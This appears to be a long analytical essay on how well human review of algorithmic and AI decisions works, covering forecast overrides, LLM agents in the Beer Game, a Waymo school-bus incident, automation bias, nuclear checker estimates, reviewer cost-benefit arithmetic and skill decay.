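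Goodwin and Fildes analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only around half of the products. They note that planners sometimes adjust a forecast because the previous one was badly wrong. The software already has a record of that error, so the adjustment may not add any new information.

Planners' overrides reflect their opinions of the software as well as their knowledge of the products. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was switching to AI-based forecasts. The software's performance strongly affected how people used its forecasts, but the label "AI" changed how they interpreted that performance.

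### Merchants who change stock decisions

Fildes and Goodwin measured accuracy, but a more accurate forecast doesn't always earn more money. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured profit in a randomised experiment at an American car-parts retailer. The retailer's software proposed removing slow-selling products from particular stores. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these proposals, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

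In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but for products new to the market they raised it by more than 23%. Most of the products were older parts, so the losses on those outweighed the gains.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think that the buyers did well with new parts because they talked to suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealerships repair it with parts they buy directly from manufacturers, so the manufacturers see the demand before retailers do. Buyers told the researchers that they often exchanged such information with suppliers. The retailer's data didn't contain those conversations, so a better model wouldn't have helped.

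A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele tested letting merchants change the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used. This raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. The results may differ because these merchants corrected an input, while the buyers in the earlier trial could reject the algorithm's final decision. This is only a guess, since the experiments differed in other ways too.

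Forecasts for new products were more accurate when merchants could intervene, according to the web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele. The average squared forecast error for these products, scaled by the number of stores, was 5.98 under automation and 2.35 when merchants could intervene. For established products, the error was almost the same, at 2.26 and 2.25 respectively.

The 24 merchants probably had useful information about some products, but they also changed the forecasts for many others. The appendix ranks 17,476 products by gross margin (unit sales times profit per unit) and divides them into tenths. Merchants' changes raised profit in the top three tenths, appeared to reduce it in three lower ones and had no clear effect in the other four. Yet among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for about 82% of the high-margin ones and 79% of the low-margin ones.

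### When an adjustment adds noise

Kesavan and colleagues also work out what it takes for an adjustment to improve a forecast. Let ε be the software's error, meaning its forecast minus the true demand, and let η be the merchant's change. The error that remains is ε + η. Its variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter, is:

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

When the merchant's changes vary from product to product, Var(η) is positive and adds to the total scatter. Only the last term, the covariance, can offset this. It is negative when the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The total scatter falls only if Cov(ε, η) is less than −½ Var(η).

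In the spare-parts experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance, but they also tended to oppose the software's errors, which removed about 4,130. On net, the variance fell by about 1,770, so the merchants comfortably passed the test.

A planner can be right about which way to adjust a forecast and still make it less accurate. Suppose a food distributor's software forecasts that shops will need 110 pallets of tinned tomatoes, and they will actually need 100. A planner who has heard that a promotion is ending early is right to lower the forecast. But if she lowers it by 25 pallets, it will be 15 too low instead of 10 too high.

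She might overcorrect because she doesn't know that the software has already allowed for part of the change. Showing people more of what the algorithm does could help. As an example of this approach, Baek and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) on collaboration when the person has private information.

### Packers and drivers

People sometimes depart from an instruction without trying to improve on it. In Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which box to use and in what order to fill it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages and that doing so slowed packing.

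They distinguish two kinds of deviation from the algorithm's instructions. In an *information deviation*, the packer finds a better solution using information the algorithm lacks, perhaps because she can feel that a coat won't fold any smaller. In a *complexity deviation*, she is unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly. In both cases, the warehouse's records might show only that she took a bigger box.

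Sun and colleagues then trained software to predict when packers would switch to a bigger box and to change the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, this reduced switching among the targeted packages from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut their average packing time by 4.5%. So an algorithm can learn some of what workers know, or at least some of what they do, without anyone writing it down. But the experiment didn't test whether each switch was wise, and software that learns from workers' behaviour can also learn their bad habits.

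The same question arises when a driver leaves the optimised route. She may know that lorries block the supermarket's loading bay until ten, or she may just prefer a road she has driven for years. Comparing her mileage with the planned mileage won't show which is true, because the shorter route could have left her waiting outside the bay. A fair test would also count the waiting time, the condition of the food on arrival and any trouble the detour caused other people.

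### Language-model agents against human teams

In the experiments so far, people either took advice from software or corrected it. Researchers have also let language models run a whole supply chain and compared the results with those of human teams. The usual setting is the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s in which four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Unsold stock and unfilled orders cost money, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

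Human teams tend to play badly. When stock runs low, they order too much, partly because they forget about beer already on its way. Each player exaggerates the change in orders passed to the next, so a small change in customer demand becomes a huge swing in orders at the factory. This is called the *bullwhip effect*.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each of the four roles to a language-model agent. In the best arrangement, the agents' costs were 80% lower than those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played in teams over three years.

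That arrangement gave the agents some help. A central program told all four what customers were buying that week, which only the retailer sees in the standard game, and a budget cap prevented panic orders. It is fairer to compare the students with agents that had no such help. Of these, Qwen-3 4B, a small model, still cut costs by 77% compared with the students, and GPT-5 mini cut them by 33%. GPT-4o mini, an older model, did worse than the students. So the strongest agents owed most of their advantage to better ordering.

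More information didn't always improve the agents' decisions. When they received five weeks of demand history with an analysis of its volatility, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than when they saw only the current week's demand. Data on stock and on shipments in transit, which usually help people, were of little use to the agents and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

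Other experiments had mixed results. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), agents built on Llama and Qwen models mostly failed to use shared inventory information to steady their orders. With GPT-4, orders from the retailer and wholesaler became steadier, but those from the distributor and factory swung wildly. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), by contrast, every group of agents ordered more steadily with shared information, and more steadily than people did. Anyone who plans to replace a dispatcher's phone calls with a data feed should therefore test the feed with the model that will use it.

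Long and colleagues also found that costs varied when they repeated the same 25-week game 30 times. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644. Customer demand was identical each time, so the agents caused the variation, which grew from week to week and from the retailer up to the factory. Taking a majority vote among 100 answers for every order didn't fix the problem. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked a stable ordering policy, so voting mostly repeated the same faulty reasoning. Further training and limits on orders both helped.

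We can't learn much about contextual judgement from the Beer Game, however, because every relevant fact is a number and the players have no supplier to call or customer to disappoint. The students failed at arithmetic and patience, which are two of the things a dispatcher would most like software to handle.

Baek and colleagues ran a classroom experiment that was closer to her job, in which 69 participants each played three ordering games based on real sales data. When participants made the final decision after reading a language model's recommendation and reasoning, they scored 0.534 on average. The same software scored 0.482 without a person, and participants scored 0.466 when they saw only the inventory formula's recommendation. When the model made the orders and people could only offer it guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, so the gain seems to have depended on people having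 the final say.

The average could be higher even if people and the model didn't improve on each other, because weaker players might have copied the model while stronger ones ignored it. To check, Baek and colleagues compared two distributions of scores: *a*, the better of a player's own score and the model's, and *b*, a player's score when working with the model. Nobody played the same game both ways, so the comparison gives only the minimum share of players who gained from working with the model. If 70% of the *a* scores fall below some level and only 40% of the *b* scores do, at least 30% of players must have gained. The actual minimum was 30% to 60% of players, depending on the game. Some players must also have lost, because the average individual gain was clearly positive in only one of the three games.

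These people probably knew very little that the model didn't. They raised orders after a jump in demand, noticed that some deliveries were never going to arrive, and remembered that blazers sell better in autumn. The model could do all of these things but sometimes failed to. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and models used the same kind of reasoning, but their mistakes differed enough that each could catch some of the other's. That benefit could shrink as models improve. The information the car-parts buyers got from talking to suppliers would remain useful until somebody put it into the software.

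### Do people handle surprise better?

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that infrastructure needs human judgement for what they call systemic surprises, such as a regional blackout. They say AI learns from past data and can deal with uncertainty that statistics can describe, such as the normal variation in demand for electricity. A systemic surprise lies outside the assumptions behind the model. A small fault may spread through connected networks, and power and communications often carry it into other sectors. The software might then do nothing, repeat an earlier response that no longer fits, or behave erratically.

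According to Sharma and Pursiainen, people are better than the systems at interpreting a situation in context, making moral judgements and redefining the problem. People can also improvise in a crisis by drawing on old routines and imagining new ones. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore want people to set the goals in a crisis.

Sharma and Pursiainen base this argument, like their categories of oversight, on earlier literature, and they don't compare people and software in the same emergency. They also concede that stress, too much information and bias make human decisions worse in a crisis, although their argument depends on people deciding well then. An event that the model's engineers didn't foresee will probably surprise the operator on duty too.

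Newer models weaken the argument a little. In tests by Baek and colleagues, language models sometimes recognised that an order was lost without being warned that orders could vanish. But a lost order is a mild surprise, and the researchers had thought of it when they designed the test.

A more modest version of the argument, which avoids these problems, is that people can often get new information and change the goal. A railway controller facing a spreading power failure can ring the grid operator, send someone to look at a substation, and abandon the timetable to get passengers out of a tunnel. She can do this without predicting the failure better than software would, as long as she has a telephone, colleagues and the authority to put the passengers ahead of the timetable.

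The San Francisco blackout partly supports Sharma and Pursiainen. According to Waymo, whose account Smith reproduces, its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The rule worked for one car at one junction, but across the city stopped cars blocked one another. Smith suggests that treating each vehicle as independent makes such a jam hard to clear.

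However, Smith also calls the conditions unusual "but still foreseeable", so better planning might have prevented much of the trouble. Human judgement was already part of the system. The cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to cross, and when many did so at once, the wait for answers added to the congestion.

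## How often does a human check catch an error?

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistants a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

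*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car with nobody in it that approached a school bus from the opposite direction. It was daylight and the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus, and a fourth passed before the assistant answered. A car behind the Waymo followed it past the bus. There was no crash.

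The software's first decision was therefore right, and the human check led to a worse one. If nobody had answered, the car might have stayed where it was. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce errors, and this case is a clear example.

The NTSB has established what the assistant was asked, how they answered and the order of events, but not yet the probable cause. Its final report will have to explain what the assistant saw, for how long, and why they answered "No". It should also address whether the car's sensors detected the stop arms and, if so, why the software gave more weight to the assistant's answer.

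It is also unclear whether the car would have driven on without an answer. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off again too early. According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, this could happen when the software "determined that it may be impeding the school bus". Waymo had finished updating its cars by mid-November, so the January incident may have a different cause.

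Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection caused the error. The NTSB does not mention a licence, but the assistant's location shows that they were not one of Waymo's staff in the Philippines. A slow connection is an unlikely cause, because Waymo's typical delay to its American centres is a fraction of a second and the bus was there for much longer.

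### Can the car reject a wrong answer?

Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo claimed only that its software "can also reject" suggestions if it determines that doing so is appropriate. The Austin case shows that this safeguard failed at least once, which is consistent with Waymo's claim because software that can reject an answer may still accept a bad one.

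The safeguard probably works better against collisions than against rule violations. Waymo said in its recall documents that the sensors for avoiding people and other vehicles remained fully functional while its cars drove past stopped buses. But school bus laws also protect children who are still hidden in front of the bus and about to step out. To follow those laws, the car has to know whether the bus's signals are active, which was the question it had sent to a human.

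We can't work out how often assistants are wrong from one wrong answer. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen school-bus violations in Austin, but not how many involved an assistant. We also don't know how many times assistants have answered the same question correctly.

Most of these violations would probably have gone unnoticed in a city without cameras on its buses. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses have cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing a violation happen. Without a camera, the January exchange might have looked like any other request that an assistant answered promptly.

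Most of the incidents happened after the software update, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. It also maintains that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, but Koopman's rough calculation suggests they may have been ten times worse. The final NTSB report may settle some of this, but Koopman expects it to take one to two years, and the agency's recommendations are not binding.

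### Why people miss errors they could have seen

Psychologists have long known that people miss things in plain view, though that may not explain what happened in Austin. Three effects matter most for oversight, and they don't all apply to the same jobs.

Attention falls during long periods of watching. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported experiments prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and over a quarter in each half-hour after that. Most of the decline came early, so only a very short shift would have prevented it.

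This is a problem for a supervisor who watches a screen all day for faults, but less of one for a remote assistant who gets a prompt when a vehicle needs help. Watching the dial was also much duller than working in a real control room, where an engineer takes calls and makes decisions, so the exact percentages don't apply there.

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything gave up each search sooner.

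Better software can leave fewer errors undetected, even though reviewers miss a larger share of errors when they are rarer. At these miss rates, a reviewer checking 1,000 pictures would miss 16 tools if there were 100 to find, but only three if there were ten. The number of missed tools falls even though the miss rate almost doubles. The reviewer does become less valuable, finding 84 tools in the first case and seven in the second for the same day's work.

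The third effect is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. Unlike the other two, it involves software pointing the reviewer towards the wrong answer. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges were always correct and the students had been told so.

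Trained professionals make the same mistake as students in a laboratory, who may not care very much about a simulated aircraft. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans along with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, so these results do not depend on the quality of any AI model.

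A dispatcher who approves reroutes is more exposed to this third effect than to the first. The software shows her a warehouse, an arrival time and a cost, which make the proposal look finished. According to the published facts, however, the car sent the Austin assistant a question without a recommended answer, so the assistant had nothing to defer to.

All three effects concern errors that the reviewer could have detected from the information in front of her, unlike a broken cold store that never appears on the dispatcher's screen. According to Gaube and colleagues, whether a reviewer catches an error depends on whether it is detectable, on her ability, and on what she can do about it. Organisational pressures, such as speed targets, can weaken a review further.

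### What the nuclear industry assumes about checkers

Engineers who assess the risk of a nuclear accident need a number for the chance that a checker misses somebody's mistake. One standard source is Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and known by its report number, NUREG/CR-1278. Their main estimates are these:

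| Kind of check | Estimated chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Routine check without written material | 20% |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check, such as taking a measurement | 1% |
| Second person checking the same routine work | 50% |

The differences between the rows are probably more useful than the percentages. A one-off check catches a larger share of errors than a routine one because the checker is more alert. The hands-on check catches the largest share because the checker collects her own evidence. For a dispatcher, the closest equivalent to taking a measurement is to phone the northern warehouse and ask if the cold store is running.

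Swain and Guttmann say they had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated their numbers from their own experience of weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors. In those studies, inspectors found between 30% and 90% of defects. They found fewer when defects were rare (1% of items or less), when they inspected passively, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once. People who review freight decisions often work under all three conditions.

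The estimates are very uncertain. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of missing an error in a routine check with a checklist at 5% to 50%, and the upper end rises to 90% without written material. They also assume that the checker can see the error directly, without interpretation. A checker can see whether a valve is open, but judging whether a reroute is sensible requires facts about traffic, warehouses and customers, so a 10% miss rate is probably optimistic for a dispatcher.

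Checkers miss many errors because they don't expect to find any. A checker who believes that an operator is reliable tends to assume that the work is correct, and Swain and Guttmann write that such a checker will often fail to "see" even a clearly visible error. If the operator is a novice, the checker may take extra care. Checkers would presumably treat software with a long record of good decisions like a reliable colleague.

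Swain and Guttmann also consider the objection that checking makes the first worker careless. They think this hardly ever outweighs the benefit, because the worker's error rate would have to rise enormously to cancel out a checker who catches 90% of errors. Autonomous software doesn't become careless because a person will check its output, so the worry is usually that the person may check less carefully because the software has already processed the problem.

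The estimates apply only to checks that somebody carries out. Swain and Guttmann describe a factory where an assembler had to tighten a part while an inspector looked over his shoulder. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in his own procedures and read the meter on the wrench. Instead he asked the assembler what the torque should be, watched for a while and said it was fine. The assembler didn't read the meter either, because he was looking back at the inspector. An analyst who credited this inspection with catching 90% of errors would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

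Supervisors who rely on their staff catch errors least often. If an operator forgets a supervisor's instruction to reopen a valve, Swain and Guttmann estimate a 90% chance that the supervisor will go on believing it is open. Supervisors rarely check because operators forget a single instruction only about once in 1,000 times.

### Why a second checker adds less than expected

Two checkers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% (10% of 10%) only if they are *independent*, meaning that an error the first one misses is no harder than average for the second to catch.

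A second check is rarely independent of the first. The second checker may look at the same screen, have the same training and trust the same software. She also knows that someone has already checked the work. Swain and Guttmann say that later checkers don't expect to find anything and may regard the job as "make-work".

To allow for this, their handbook has five levels of dependence. Let N be the chance that the second checker misses an error when she works alone. The formulas below give the chance that she misses an error *that the first checker has already missed*. The last column multiplies this by 10%, the first checker's chance of missing an error, to give the chance that both miss it.

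| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate, after a first miss | With N = 10% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

At high dependence, the pair misses 5.5% of errors, compared with 1% if the checkers were independent. The second checker therefore cuts the number of misses by roughly half instead of nine-tenths. Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high dependence when two people check the same routine work, and they round the 55% to 50% for simplicity. They advise analysts to give no credit for a third checker.

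These formulas are a way of making expert judgement consistent, not a law of nature, but some evidence points in the same direction. Swain and Guttmann recount an experiment with experienced inspectors at an electronics factory, in which the first inspection found 45% of the defects. A second inspection that was equally good at finding the remaining defects would have found about another 25%. Instead, the second and third inspections each found about 15%, and after the sixth essentially nothing more turned up. The inspectors knew it was a test and took it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expect repeated checks in ordinary work to do worse.

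Lower motivation is one possible explanation, but the defects that survived the first inspection may also have been harder to see. The difference matters to an organisation because a keener second reviewer would help if the problem is motivation, but not if the defects are hard to see. Two dispatchers who read the same incorrect temperature record will both approve the trip to the broken cold store, however careful they are. A second reviewer who phones the warehouse while the first reads the screen is much closer to being independent.

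### Do people and AI do better together?

The handbook's estimates describe people who check other people. For people who work with AI, the broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* pools the results of 106 experiments, each of which measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed.

On average, people and automated systems working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results vary within an experiment). This effect is small to moderate, but it suggests that adding a person to a good system doesn't necessarily improve it. The combination did do better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

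Combining people with an AI tended to improve on the people's results when the people were better to begin with, and to worsen the AI's results when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds in pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who could barely distinguish fake reviews from real ones had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI, so they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

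If that explanation is correct, a dispatcher's overrides should improve the decisions she understands better than the software models them, and make the rest worse. The car-parts buyers fit this fairly well, since their overrides helped only with new products.

Still, the meta-analysis is an imperfect guide to oversight. In most of the experiments, a person received advice and then made a decision. Few resemble the job of a supervisor who watches a running system and can stop it, or of an assistant who waits for a vehicle to request help. The AI's errors were also usually frequent, as they have to be in a short experiment, whereas a reviewer on the job may go days without seeing one. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of the AI systems in them are now old. Newer systems beat people at more tasks, which would make losses more common if the pattern above holds,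 but their explanations may also be better.

Later results are mixed. In Baek and colleagues' ordering games, people with the final say outscored the model alone, a more encouraging result than the meta-analysis would suggest. But the players were making routine orders and weren't looking for a rare, serious fault.

Average accuracy is a flawed measure of oversight because it treats every mistake alike, so wrongly rejecting a reroute counts the same as spoiling a lorry-load of food. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if the errors she stops are bad enough.

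### When does checking pay?

We can calculate how bad they have to be. The distributor's software makes 1,000 decisions a week, ten of them wrong. Suppose the reviewer catches 70% of the wrong decisions, the same rate as in the searches for rare tools, and mistakenly rejects 5% of the sound ones.

She then stops seven errors and lets three through. She also rejects 5% of the 990 sound decisions, or about 50. Roughly seven of every eight decisions she rejects were sound. Her manager might well conclude that she is obstructive, even though she catches most of the errors.

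Let M be the average cost of an error that goes ahead, R the average cost of a wrong rejection, and W the cost of the reviewer's time. Her work pays if the errors she stops would have cost more than everything else:

7M > 49.5R + W

Leaving her wages aside, M must be more than about seven times R. A chilled load probably meets this condition easily, since the food is worth far more than a short delay. The condition may not hold for a pallet of tinned tomatoes that arrives at a slightly inconvenient warehouse.

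Suppose an error costs £300, a wrong rejection costs £20, and the reviewer's time costs £24 an hour. Each week, stopping seven errors saves £2,100, the wrong rejections cost £990, and the reviewer's nearly 17 hours on the task cost £400. This leaves the distributor £710 better off. If she caught only four errors, it would lose £190 a week by employing her.

The break-even point moves a lot when the assumptions change:

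| Assumption | Errors stopped | Sound decisions lost | An error must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 7 | 49.5 | 7.1 wrong rejections |
| She wrongly rejects 1% instead of 5% | 7 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| She catches 30% instead of 70% | 3 | 49.5 | 16.5 |
| The software makes five errors instead of ten | 3.5 | 49.8 | 14.2 |

The easiest improvement here would be for the reviewer to reject fewer good decisions, though discussions of oversight tend to focus on missed errors. Sound decisions outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, so a small change in how often she rejects them has a large effect. The same imbalance makes checking every decision harder to justify as software improves. Halving the errors doubles the break-even point, even if she stays just as attentive when errors are rarer.

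A second reviewer catches fewer errors than the first does for each sound decision she wrongly rejects, because the first has already removed most of the errors. Suppose she has the same rates as the first reviewer, works independently, and can reject anything the first approved. She would stop about two more errors and wrongly reject another 47 sound decisions, so the second review would be worthwhile only if an error did over 22 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If her judgment depended on the first reviewer's at the level the handbook calls high dependence, she would stop only one more error.

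The calculation uses average costs, but some errors cost more than others. For example, 200 of the 1,000 decisions might concern chilled food and contain five of the ten errors. If the reviewer checked only those, at the same rates, she would stop 3.5 errors and lose about ten sound decisions, which lowers the break-even point to 2.8. She would also have five minutes for each decision instead of one, long enough to phone a warehouse.

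Each of these results depends on the 70% and the 5%, and a real distributor wouldn't know either figure. It could estimate the first by mixing known errors in with the real decisions, and the second by checking whether a sample of the rejected plans would have worked.

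## Why does review become nominal?

The distributor's calculation favoured keeping a reviewer because she caught 70% of the software's errors. That rate depends on the distributor as well as on her. The same dispatcher could catch almost no errors if the distributor changed what it rewards or stopped her from phoning warehouses.

### Targets and blame

An output target is probably the easiest way to make review nominal. A call to the northern warehouse takes about five minutes, and the reviewer has one minute per decision on average, so every call uses up the time for four other decisions. If her manager counts only the decisions she clears by Friday, she will soon stop calling. The target may leave her only a few seconds per case, which is enough time only to approve, since to reject she must give a reason and find another warehouse.

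Blame can have the same effect even when she has plenty of time. As before, let M be the cost of an error that goes ahead and R the cost of a wrong rejection. If p is the chance that a proposal is wrong, approving it costs p × M on average and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × R. Rejection is the cheaper choice whenever:

p > R / (M + R)

With the earlier figures of £300 and £20, the distributor should want the dispatcher to reject any proposal that has more than about a 6% chance of being wrong. But she has her own M and R. When she rejects a sound plan, the food arrives late and the log records her rejection. When she approves a bad one, she can say the software proposed it. If a wrong approval brings her a tenth of the trouble that a wrong rejection does, she is safer approving any proposal unless she is at least 91% sure it is wrong, and a rumour about a broken cold store won't make her that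 sure.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes operators who don't override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if its recommendation later turns out to be correct. It gives no figures for how common this is. If a company punished bad approvals instead of mistaken overrides, operators checking food shipments would reject too many to protect themselves, leaving good food in trailers.

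### The power to refuse

Some reviewers have no power to reject what they review. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

More often, people have formal authority but don't use it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Rail transportation safety investigation report R19W0002* describes a train crew that reacted late to restrictive signals. The engineer was tired, and an automated driving aid had left him with less to do. The conductor was inexperienced and deferred to him on how to run the train. A dispatcher in her first month is in a similar position with software that her manager chose.

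A reviewer can also have time and authority but no information beyond what the software shows her. Companies sometimes cause this by accident. If a distributor closes the regional office that she used to call for news, the proposals on her screen will look as complete as before.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Review also becomes nominal because people lose the skill to judge a system's work when they no longer do that work themselves. This cause acts more slowly and is harder to reverse. Bainbridge made the classic argument for it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly about chemical plants and similar processes.

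"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) notes that a designer may think human operators are unreliable and so automate as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

An operator needs practice to take over from the system, but she no longer gets any. Bainbridge says that physical skills, especially fine timing, deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. When she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

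The same applies to knowledge. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need time to build a picture of what the process is doing now. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer doesn't have that time.

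An operator who only watches the plant will lapse in attention, as people did in Mackworth's dial experiments. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes make operators write a log to keep them attentive. But Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are", and a dispatcher can click a button with even less attention.

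Bainbridge's most serious objection is that judging the computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for the operator. If the company installed the computer because it decides better than a person, the operator has no clear basis for deciding that it is wrong. Operators can't repeat its calculations in real time, so they can only ask whether the result seems acceptable.

That last step goes too far for some jobs. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and a dispatcher who has heard about the broken cold store doesn't need to calculate better than the software. The step applies much better to a reviewer who has the same data as the computer but less ability to process it.

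Bainbridge also worried that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would never acquire. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training. A company that automates to save on staff is unlikely to budget for that training.

### Do skills really fade?

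Bainbridge's paper contains few measurements, and later evidence supports some parts of her argument better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising a failed instrument. This is more worrying for reviewers than Bainbridge's point about manual skill, because their work is mainly mental.

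*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres began using AI in other colonoscopies. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

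Comparable before-and-after figures for grid engineers, train dispatchers or freight planners are hard to find, and accident reports don't fill the gap very well. The Canadian investigators blamed the engineer's reduced vigilance and fatigue, which might pass after a day's rest, whereas lost skill takes much longer to rebuild. Still, good evidence from similar jobs makes it reasonable to expect skill loss in planning and control rooms.

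### Seventeen hours at Marshall

At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline called Line 6B broke in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Its owner, Enbridge, controlled it from Edmonton, Canada, where staff were finishing a planned shutdown. They didn't discover the break for more than 17 hours and restarted the line twice in the meantime. According to the NTSB's *Marshall, Michigan* (2012), those restarts pumped out 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons that escaped. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil.

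The leak-detection software compared expected flow and pressure with readings from the pipe, and it raised an alarm within minutes of the break. NTSB's *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)* (2012), a factual report based on call transcripts, data logs and interviews, shows how the staff explained away that alarm and the ones that followed.

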